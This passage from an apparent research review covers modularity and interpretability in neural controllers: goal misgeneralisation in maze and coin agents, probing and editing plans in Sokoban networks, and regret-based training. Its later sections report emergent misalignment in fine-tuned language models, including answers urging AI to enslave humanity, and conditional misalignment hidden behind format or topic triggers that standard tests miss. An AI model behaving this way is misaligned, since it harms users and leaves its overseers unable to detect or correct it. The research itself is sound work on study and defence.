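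Results from a small number of parts may not hold for a larger number. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, single networks were competitive when there were few rules but fell behind perfect specialists as the number of rules grew. Learned routing also got worse. Li and colleagues' controller has only one boundary between modules. A controller with 20 modules has 190 pairs of modules that might affect each other, and the two-arm experiment is not enough to predict how those pairs would behave.

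The experimenters also chose each distribution shift and usually changed one thing at a time, such as the strength of a push or the number of legs. A robot in use may encounter a slippery floor, a worn motor and a misleading reflection at the same time. Li and colleagues point out that their results come only from simulation and that most robots have motors at their joints instead of muscles. They recommend tests on physical robots and on tasks in which the two arms handle the same object.

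Nearly all the failures in these experiments were failures of skill, such as dropping below a target level, missing a position or sorting a list wrongly. The tasks gave the controllers little opportunity to pursue an unintended goal competently, so a modular controller's better score is not evidence that it would avoid goal misgeneralisation.

The experiments mainly measured performance and did not require anyone to predict which controllers would fail, or how. Good average performance could have been a poor guide to whether and how a controller would fail. For example, the single network appeared to recover at high noise, but a stronger push showed that the arm was hardly resisting.

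## What trained controllers look like inside

It can be hard to tell how a controller works from its success rate, as it was with the simulated arm. Researchers can learn more by recording the activity of every unit in a trained network and then changing it. They have used these methods to study whether specialised or general parts form when no designer imposes them, and whether knowing about those parts makes a controller easier to predict. The most detailed results, published between 2021 and 2025, come from small networks that classify images or play simple games.

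### Separate wiring with mixed functions

Béna and Goodman tested for specialisation under conditions nearly ideal for it. Their network receives two handwritten digits and has to output one of them if both are odd or both are even, and the other if not. It has two modules of 25 neurons each, and in the main experiment each module receives only one digit. The modules can solve the task if each recognises its own digit and passes on a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. An engineer who saw the wiring diagram would probably expect each module to specialise in its own digit.

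The researchers varied the number of connections between the modules and measured specialisation in three ways.

| Measure | What the researchers did | What a specialised module should show |
|---|---|---|
| **Probing** | Froze the network and trained a small extra network to name a digit from one module's activity | The extra network can name the module's own digit but not the other |
| **Ablation** | Trained a readout to name a digit from both modules' activity, then silenced one module | Only the silenced module's digit becomes hard to name |
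| **Correlation** | Kept one digit fixed, varied the other and compared the module's activity | The activity hardly changes when only the other digit varies |

All three measures produced broadly similar results. The modules were only weakly specialised even when structural modularity Q was above 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to about 69 of the 625 possible connections between modules in each direction. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Béna and Goodman found little or no specialisation at a Q of 0.35 in their 2021 experiment, which used modules of 100 neurons and partly different measures. Two of the three measures in that experiment began to rise only above a Q of 0.49, where fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections remained in each direction.

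A likely reason is that the spare connections can carry much more than one bit. Each module can then learn about the other's digit, and the training objective doesn't discourage this.

The modules specialised more when resources were scarce. The number of connections between them mattered most when each module saw only its own digit. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and specialisation began when a single module became too small to recognise two digits. The modules specialised less if the two digits were often equal, because either digit was then a good predictor of the other.

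In some of the networks, each module produced an answer and the network used the more confident one. Training often led one module to make most of the decisions. This module needed information about both digits, so it scored low on specialisation, although Béna and Goodman point out that deciding could itself count as a speciality. An engineer who looked only for a specialist in each digit would have missed this division of labour.

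Specialisation also changed while a network was running. In densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, and it kept falling if the digits were noisy. When only one digit was visible, both modules came to represent it. An ablation test could therefore give different results depending on when the engineer runs it. In a quiet corridor, a robot's charging module might deal only with charging, but in a busy one it might also affect steering.

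### Clusters that nobody designed

Béna and Goodman fixed the broad division of the wiring and left the functions to training. The experiments in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) left the division to training as well. The researchers treated each neuron as a point and each connection as a line between points, then used an algorithm to look for groups with strong internal connections and weak external ones. A standard score for such a division is the normalised cut,

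n-cut = Σᵢ (connection strength leaving group i) / (total connection strength of the neurons in group i).

Lower scores mean clearer clusters. If two groups each have a total strength of 100, and 10 of that crosses between them, the score is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Two equal groups drawn at random would have about half their strength crossing, for a score of about 1.

Trained networks were typically more clusterable than networks with random starting weights. However, training changes the sizes of the weights, and a few very large weights could produce apparent clusters by themselves. Trained networks were often still more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights, so training had arranged the weights into groups as well as changing their sizes.

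A cluster of neurons found in a network's wiring may not do anything distinctive. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a test that removes a cluster's neurons from one layer and compares the damage with that from removing random neurons. Filan's thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), which brings this research together, distinguishes a group's importance from its coherence. A group is important if the network performs worse without it, and coherent if its neurons respond consistently to particular features of the input.

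Suppose removing one group of neurons lowers a network's accuracy by 30 percentage points on cats and 2 on lorries, while removing another lowers it by 16 on both. The average loss is the same, but only the first group appears specialised. The researchers measured how uneven the losses were by their range across classes. They also generated images that strongly activated each group, to see whether its neurons responded to something in common.

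Clustering found groups that were both important and coherent, but Filan reports that not all the groups were. An engineer would therefore need to test each cluster before treating it as a specialist. These networks classified images, so the results don't show how often useful clusters form in a robot's controller.

Developers can encourage clusters by adding a term to the training objective or choosing suitable starting weights. The clusterability researchers tried both. Béna and Goodman's results are a reason to check what such clusters do.

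### Two unintended goals in one agent

Separate components can also learn different unintended goals. The coin-game agent of Langosco and colleagues had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward the agent could still expect. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The coin was always beside the end wall in training, so neither component had to distinguish it from its surroundings.

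Across 950 images with and without a visible coin, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no noticeable difference. The critic had apparently learned to value the end wall.

An experiment with a wall that the agent could pass through tested whether the actor had learned the same thing as the critic. If the actor had followed the critic's values, the agent would have stayed near the wall. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor seemed to have learned "move right", while the critic had learned something closer to "reach the wall". The intended goal was to reach the coin.

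Examining the part of an agent that seems to contain its goal may therefore not be enough to predict its behaviour. An engineer who had examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

Filan studied a simpler form of the problem by training networks to predict the coin game's reward directly. The networks had low error on ordinary test images but badly mispredicted the reward in unfamiliar ones. The real coin is worth 10 points, but after one image was adjusted 128 times to raise its predicted reward, a network predicted 1,401 points for it, even though it was by then mostly random-looking pixels. Inspecting the networks showed that they represented the relevant features poorly, but not what they were computing instead, so it could reveal a problem without showing how the networks would behave.

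In another of their games, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, after they excluded cases where the red line blocked the way. The right choice was unclear because training had never separated colour from shape. Looking inside the agent could have shown that colour mattered more to its choice, but not which feature its designers wanted.

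### A maze network with context-dependent goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. The walls differed in every maze, but in the simplest version the cheese was always in the top right corner. The agents learned to find their way through the mazes, but when the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the agents went to the corner and ignored the cheese. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Larger regions made the agents better at seeking the cheese, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

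Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It had 3.5 million parameters and had trained with the cheese inside a 5×5 square of positions at the top right. They recorded which way the network went in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated.

They tried to predict its choice from three distances: from the corner to the cheese in a straight line, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese in steps. They fitted a formula of the form

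P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃))),

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances and the b values are weights chosen to fit the data. On mazes that they had kept out of the fitting, the formula was right 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, so the three distances removed a little over a third of the wrong guesses.

Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursued several goals and that the context influenced which one it followed. Its choice between the cheese and the corner was therefore not random. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese affected the choice even after they allowed for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall could be close in a straight line but many steps away, so the network was responding partly to how near the cheese looked. An engineer who assumed that it only compared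 the lengths of routes would have missed this. The findings were mostly similar in more than a dozen other networks with different training regions.

### Changing the maze network's target

Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. The layer contained 128 grids of activity, called channels, each with 16 by 16 values. They inspected the channels visually and found 11 in which high activity marked the location of the cheese.

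To test whether the rest of the network used this information, they replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carried something else.

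A much smaller change could redirect the network. Mini and colleagues set just one of the layer's 32,768 values, in a single channel, to 5.5. The network then often went towards the place in the maze that corresponded to that value and ignored the real cheese. In some mazes it ignored that place, just as the original network sometimes ignored cheese. It was easier to steer the network to places near its usual route to the top right corner than to distant ones.

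To measure this control, the researchers calculated the probability of following the direct path to a target and adjusted it for the path's length. For a path of n steps, the score was

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where each p is the probability of the correct next move. In small mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had exactly those probabilities, the network would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only 1.3 or 2.6 per cent of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

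The 11 channels are a specialised component that training spread through part of a single network. Several of them carry similar information, so ablating only one could be misleading. The researchers located only the channels that represent the intended goal, the cheese. To predict whether the network will go to the cheese, an engineer would also need to know about its tendency to go to the corner.

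### Reading a plan in a box-pushing game

Other researchers studied networks that play Sokoban and found components that represent a whole course of action. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The standard training puzzles have four boxes and a grid of ten by ten squares, including the outer walls.

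The networks used a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, with three layers that run three times before each move. They had no built-in game simulator or planning procedure, and learned by trial and error from rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for every step. Guez and colleagues had noticed that such a network solved more puzzles if it had to wait before its first move, which suggested that it used the time to plan.

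Two teams looked for the plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes, which are very simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe had to say whether the player would push a box off it later and, if so, in which direction. It calculated a score for each possible answer k,

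lₖ = wₖ · g,

where g is a list of 32 activity values for that square and wₖ is a list of learned weights. The highest score determined the answer. With four directions and "never", the probe had only 160 weights, far too few to solve a puzzle by itself. Probes that saw the board instead of the network's activity did much worse, so the network must have worked out the answers already.

A second probe read the route the player itself would take. When the researchers drew the predictions for all the squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some plans had gaps or mistakes, but many solved the puzzle.

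Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how far ahead such plans reach. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The typical training puzzle takes 30 steps to solve, so 50 steps is longer than many complete games. Forecasting every move correctly is harder. If ten forecasts were each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 35 per cent of the time.

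### Editing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, both teams edited the plan and watched what the player did. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to the network's activity h that would raise a probe's reading to a chosen level α,

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

where p is the probe's list of weights. If the reading is 5 and α is 30, this adds just enough of p to raise the reading by 25. If the reading is already above 30, it changes nothing. The table gives the percentage of edits that had the intended effect.

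| Test | Edits to box movements | Edits to the player's route |
|---|---|---|
| **Bush and colleagues, specially built puzzles** | 56 to 81 | 90 to 99 |
| **The same puzzles, edits with random weights** | 4 to 32 | 28 to 34 |
| **Taufeeque and colleagues, hard puzzles, average** | 49 | 7 |
| **Taufeeque and colleagues, hard puzzles, best case** | 82 | 21 |

Both teams could change where the boxes went, but they disagreed about the player's route. Differences between their puzzles probably explain much of the disagreement. Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long solution, then steered the network towards the long one. Taufeeque and colleagues edited steps in ordinary hard puzzles, where many detours would be useless or ruin the solution.

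Edits often failed when they would have got a box stuck. The best-case figures therefore count a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious dead end. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually replaced the inferior plan with a better one. This is useful if a fault has corrupted the plan, but an operator who wants the network to follow a different route would have to keep intervening.

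The plan also helps explain why the player sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a puzzle without touching a box, although every step cost it reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plans were less accurate when these circles began than at comparable moments, and improved faster while the player was circling. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the player then followed the path it had taken after circling for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of the puzzles. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network time to plan, although from the outside it would have looked like a malfunction.

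The teams interpreted the planning process differently. Bush and colleagues saw plans grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and saw the network drop routes that turned out to be blocked. They compared this to a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find several plans in the network at once, or any estimate of how good each plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves one plan by rules of thumb instead of generating several and choosing the best. It is therefore unclear whether the network is a learned optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The two teams shared a member and studied the same design, so their agreement that the network makes plans is not fully independent evidence.

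### Larger puzzles and a sudden limit

The network's planning layers could handle puzzles that the complete network could not, because they could process a grid of any size, while the final layers accepted only a ten-by-ten grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers with simple readouts that found the next move at each square and combined the results. They fitted this replacement on 3,000 ordinary puzzles and left the planning layers unchanged.

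| Size of puzzle | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the original limits** | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| **One side longer than ten squares** | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| **Both sides longer than ten squares** | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest puzzles it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of those in training. The planning layers are therefore a general component that is useful beyond its training. But it failed to solve most of the larger puzzles, and the new readout may have caused some of these failures, since it agreed with the original layers only 78 per cent of the time on medium puzzles.

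In a separate test, the researchers used puzzles made of long zigzag corridors, which took little ingenuity to solve. The network solved all of them on grids up to 15 by 15 but failed on grids of 16 by 16 and above, however long it waited. An engineer who had tested it only up to 15 by 15 would have had no reason to expect it to fail at 16 by 16.

### When the plan is readable but the goal is not

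A supervisor who can read a general planner's plan has time to intervene before the planner acts on it. In the delivery robot example, the charger has moved from the east end of the corridor to the west. If the robot's controller forms plans like those of the Sokoban networks, a probe could show a route ending at the bare east wall, and the supervisor could stop the robot while it still had enough charge to turn round. If the controller only reacts to each camera image, the supervisor might get no such warning.

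The same planner makes an unintended goal more harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clumsy robot and a skilled planner each have the wrong goal in 5 per cent of buildings. The clumsy robot reaches that goal in 20 per cent of those buildings, and the planner in 95 per cent. The clumsy robot therefore reaches a wrong goal in 1 per cent of all buildings, and the planner in 4.75 per cent. To make the two equally safe, a supervisor would need to read the planner's plans and stop it in about 79 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise reach the wrong goal.

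Current probes may not be reliable enough to catch a bad plan before the controller acts on it. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each puzzle out of their probe data because the plan was still forming, but an early push can ruin a puzzle. Someone also has to recognise that the plan is bad. A route to a bare wall is easy to spot, but a harmful sequence of business decisions might look reasonable until its last step.

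The probes also show what the network is about to do, but not why. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the network's estimate of a plan's value and did not find it. If an intended and an unintended goal produced the same plans on ordinary puzzles, reading those plans would not show which goal the network had. Mini and colleagues could predict statistically when the maze network would go to the corner only because they had tested it on thousands of mazes where the goals conflicted.

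### Choosing levels that separate the goals

Developers can use the same kind of conflict during training to make unintended goals less likely. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied agents that could learn either an intended goal or a wrong one. In most training levels, pursuing either goal earned the same reward. In a few, the two goals called for different behaviour, for example because the cheese had been moved away from the corner.

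Ordinary training optimises average reward, so rare levels have little influence. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a wrong one require different behaviour in 1 per cent of training levels. An agent with the wrong goal can be perfect in the other 99 per cent, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops when the agent is within 0.02 of the best average, it may produce this agent. But if the goals require different behaviour in 90 per cent of levels after deployment, and the agent loses half the available reward in each of those, its average will be 0.45 below the best.

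Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed choosing levels by regret, which is

regret = best achievable reward − reward the agent achieves.

In their theoretical version, an opponent picks the levels where regret is highest, and training makes the agent do as well as possible against that opponent. An agent that ignored the cheese would meet many mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The researchers proved that if training gets within 0.02 of the ideal, the agent will fall at most 0.02 short of the best average for any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes a perfect opponent and an agent that can observe the whole level.

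They tested practical versions in three simple grid worlds: one with cheese in a corner, one with cheese on a dish, and one with keys and chests. With ordinary random sampling, agents in the corner and key worlds generalised correctly only once about 10 per cent of the levels separated the goals. In the dish world, 1 per cent was enough. The new methods, which chose levels with high regret, all succeeded in the corner world at 1 per cent, and some succeeded with even less. The share needed evidently depends on the task, since 2 per cent had greatly reduced the failure in Langosco and colleagues' coin game.

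Developers usually don't know the best achievable reward, which is the main practical difficulty. One method estimated it from the highest reward the agent had ever earned in the level. Suppose a maze offers a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, but the agent has always gone to the corner and earned 0. Its true regret is 1, but its estimated regret is 0, so the method will wrongly treat the maze as unimportant.

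Something similar seems to have happened in the key world, where agents rarely earned a high reward by chance when chests were scarce. The most flexible method did worse there than random sampling when it relied on estimated regret. When the researchers instead calculated the best achievable reward exactly, the same method was robust in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. They could do this because the worlds were small. Developers of language models can't calculate the best response to every situation, and even narrow training can change these models' behaviour broadly.

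The approach does not change the controller's structure, so the controller can keep a general planner and its flexibility. It requires an environment in which the goals can call for different behaviour, and a reward that remains correct when they do. Some of the methods can edit levels as well as select them. In further tests, suitable edits could prevent the failure even when the goals called for the same behaviour in all the original levels. For the delivery robot, the edits would have to include moving the charger. If the charger is at the east end of every simulated office, the robot will lose no reward by going east, and choosing levels by regret will not expose the mistake.

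## Training experiments on language models

A growing number of controllers use language models. An agent built on a language model receives text, such as a user's request or the contents of a file, and outputs the next command for a computer to run. It uses the same weights to write a program, interpret the program's error messages and choose which files to delete. Developers first train the model to predict a very large amount of text (pretraining), then adjust it with a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning). The model uses most of its components for many tasks, so fine-tuning it for one task may change how it does the others.

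### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues reported an extreme case in 2025, and *Nature* published the journal version in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for the hole, and the answers did not mention it. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. For example, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Nature Asia (2026) reports that it also occurred in other models, including one from Alibaba Cloud.

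The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the figure of 20 per cent comes from eight selected questions. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

In a control experiment, the users in the training data said they wanted insecure code for a course on security. The code was nearly identical to that in the main experiment, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

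Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted a model's answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

| Training | Effect on unrelated questions |
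|---|---|
| **Secure code or correct advice** | No broad misalignment |
| **Obviously wrong advice** | Broad misalignment in all eight subjects |
| **Subtly wrong advice** | Slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice |
| **Rewards for wrong answers, with no examples to copy** | Misalignment in many of the subjects tested |
| **A mixture of correct and wrong answers** | Misalignment once a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was wrong |

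One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted to make money quickly. The reward experiment is especially informative because a reward is only one number per answer and carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues took its result as a sign that the model already contained some representation of general misbehaviour, which training only had to strengthen.

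### Features that affect every subject

To look for this representation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few features, chosen from a very large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, and each corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested what each one did by changing the activity h to

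h′ = h + αd,

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.

The most effective feature responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones. Several other effective features were related to sarcasm.

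Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes insecure code more likely, which reduces the training error. But the character also influences the model's answers about money, medicine and politics. On this account, the feature that represents the character is a general component, so training on a narrow task can change behaviour on others, just as training a robot to drive better in corridors could make it worse at docking.

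Independent researchers have found similar features in four smaller models with public weights. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned each model on harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of answers were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 per cent after training on good advice. Strengthening a single feature in one of the models, without the harmful training, made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. Strengthening features picked at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect.

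Engineers cannot yet identify the responsible feature by inspection alone, so they would need to test features by changing them, as they would test a robot's modules by ablation. Only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected as suspicious could cause misalignment, and how much a feature had changed did not predict whether it would. In two of the four models, the feature that best caused misalignment did not consistently remove it.

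Nadaf tried to prevent the effect by removing the shared component beforehand. Nadaf ran the same answers twice through a 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet been fine-tuned to misbehave, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in the model's activity gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

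When Nadaf blocked the shared directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, with the shared directions blocked, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. This is good evidence that the narrow and broad effects depend on the same component, but it does not provide a way to keep one without the other. The experiment also covers only one model.

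### Why the lesson spreads

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations. In the inference account, the model uses bad code as evidence about what kind of author to imitate, and a bad author gives bad advice on everything. In the accumulation account, training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also happen to affect other behaviour.

The two accounts differ on what should happen when the same number of bad examples covers more subjects. The inference account predicts more misalignment, because bad advice in four subjects is stronger evidence of a bad author than bad advice in one. Nadaf did find more misalignment, even after allowing for the variety of the data and the effect of adding the separate changes together. But the strongest version of the inference account also predicts that there is a direction in which the model can move towards the bad author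 with almost no loss of accuracy on its original training. Nadaf found no such direction. That accuracy was about seven times as sensitive to movement along the shared directions as along random ones.

Simplicity may also favour a broad change. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, discuss a theory of learning in which the preferred solution after n examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

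nℓ + λ log n,

where ℓ is the average error per example and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose "be harmful everywhere" has an error 0.01 higher than "be harmful only in Python", but its λ is 5 lower. After 1,000 examples, the extra error costs 10 and the simplicity saves about 35, so the broad solution is preferred. After 10,000 examples, the extra error costs 100 and the simplicity saves only 46, so the narrow one is. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the theory to explain how a simple, misaligned solution could beat a more accurate one in general, and do not test it on emergent misalignment. It also describes an idealised form of learning that ordinary training may only resemble.

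Other evidence suggests that malicious data may not be necessary to cause misalignment. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on unusual tastes in art or on a preference for scatological content. Misaligned answers made up 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of their coherent answers, similar to the 4 per cent that an earlier study obtained with insecure code, although the comparison is between separate experiments. The results are still compatible with the inference account, since unusual tastes could also suggest an unusual author.

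Even the format of the data can matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples were at first enough to undo the misalignment, but that the lengths of the answers explained most of this quick recovery. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The paper concludes that the effect is more fragile than earlier reports implied.

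### What a misalignment rate leaves out

Most of these experiments use a language model as the judge. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from being counted as misaligned.

This procedure loses a good deal of information. Nadaf found that the judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the reported rate mostly depends on how often it gave one particular score. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. This is the reverse of the original finding, although Nadaf's model was smaller and the rates were low.

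A single rate can also combine different changes in behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that such a rate may count a loss of ability as a change in intentions, and reports that fine-tuning made every tested model's answers less coherent. Because generating answers is expensive, the paper's benchmark uses ten samples for each open-ended question. If a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question 5 per cent of the time, ten samples will contain no harmful answers about 60 per cent of the time.

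Taking more samples will not reveal a behaviour if the questions lack whatever triggers it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual questions, once normally and once with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

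| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, normal | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| **90%** | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

The trigger could be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, one fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

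These results change the interpretation of two earlier findings. Wang and colleagues had removed nearly all the measured misalignment with 35 short training steps on correct answers, but Dubiński and colleagues gave their models up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and the models still misbehaved when a question resembled a coding task. The other finding was that training on the educational control did not cause broad misalignment. This held for GPT-4.1 on ordinary questions, but not when the question included a statement that it was for educational purposes.

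Developers sometimes try to prevent the effect with inoculation prompting, in which an instruction in the training data presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues found that this worked on ordinary questions but turned the instruction into a trigger for the misbehaviour. Instructions with a similar form could also set it off, even if they had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model learned from answers it had produced itself, or when the answers included reasoning.

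Conditional misalignment is a form of specialisation, since the harmful behaviour occurs only in a narrow range of situations. But it makes the model harder to predict, because nobody chose which situations trigger the behaviour, and the triggers are features of the prompt that seem unimportant. Adding good data protected users in ordinary conversations but left a fault that standard tests were unlikely to find. An engineer who knew the trigger could predict the misbehaviour fairly well, but without that knowledge would probably think the model was safe.

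Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while measured misalignment was still zero. With 5 per cent insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues could already produce misaligned answers by using the Python format. The two experiments used different mixtures, so the match is only suggestive. Further experiments could usefully check whether the feature can reveal hidden triggers in general, or only in models whose fault researchers already know about.

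### Experts that a router chooses

If shared components make training in one setting change a model's behaviour in too many others, developers might prefer to divide the model into specialists. Many large language models already have parts called experts. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a learned router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of the layer's many experts, so developers can enlarge the model without using all its weights for every token.

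The router's training rewards accurate predictions and efficient use of the experts, so it need not assign one expert to law and another to chemistry, as the name "expert" might suggest. An expert could just as well handle a kind of punctuation that occurs in every subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. For a particular task, the router tends to rely on a few experts, which helps developers who want to fine-tune only the relevant ones. But learned routers do not reliably separate broad subjects, just as routers in small experimental networks often failed to give each rule its own module.

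Roland and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Golechha and colleagues encouraged separation in a network's weights by adding a term to the training objective that favoured clusters with few interactions. This made the network's circuits smaller but did not make the clusters more specialised in particular tasks.

The number of possible routes also makes behaviour hard to predict. A robot's router may have only six modules to choose from, but a language model with 32 layers, each sending a token to two of eight experts, has 28 possible pairs per layer and about 2 × 10⁴⁶ possible routes in total. Engineers can record which route a token took, but they can't test every possible route.

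Developers can instead assign experts by subject. An earlier design called DEMix did this, but had no component that all subjects shared. Each expert therefore had to learn basic language from its own data. Roland and colleagues found that DEMix performed poorly when some subjects had much less data than others.

### Modules that developers can remove

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues proposed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a design that keeps a large general component and adds small specialised ones. GRAM is meant to let a developer give knowledge of virology, for example, to a trusted laboratory but not to the public. The usual way to do this reliably is data filtering, in which the developer trains a separate model for each group of users without the data that group should not benefit from.

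Each layer of a GRAM model contains a core block and one small module for every restricted subject. If h is the layer's input, the block's output is

core(h) + m₁module₁(h) + m₂module₂(h) + …,

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Developers label the training data by subject, and the labels determine what happens.

1. For ordinary text, the core processes the text and learns from it. In a fixed share of cases, a randomly chosen module takes part and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with modules switched on or off.
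2. For text about virology, the core and the virology module process the text together. The module always learns from it. The core learns from it only with a probability p that the developers choose.
3. After training, the developers switch off the modules for subjects that a user should not have. The rest of the model continues to work.

In the largest of their detailed tests, Roland and colleagues set the probability p at 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the batches of virology text. Raising p makes the complete model more competent in virology, because the large core learns more about it, but also weakens the isolation, because whatever the core has learned remains after the module is gone. At p = 0 the core learns nothing directly from virology text, but the small module has to learn the subject without any adjustment of the core. The first step involves a similar trade-off,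 because random modules that take part in training on ordinary text too often interfere with the core and with the subjects the developers want to keep.

To compare results across subjects, the researchers use the compute ratio. They train a standard model on all the data and record how its prediction error on each subject falls. For a model under test,

compute ratio = (steps the standard model needed to reach the tested model's error) / (steps the standard model needed to reach its own final error).

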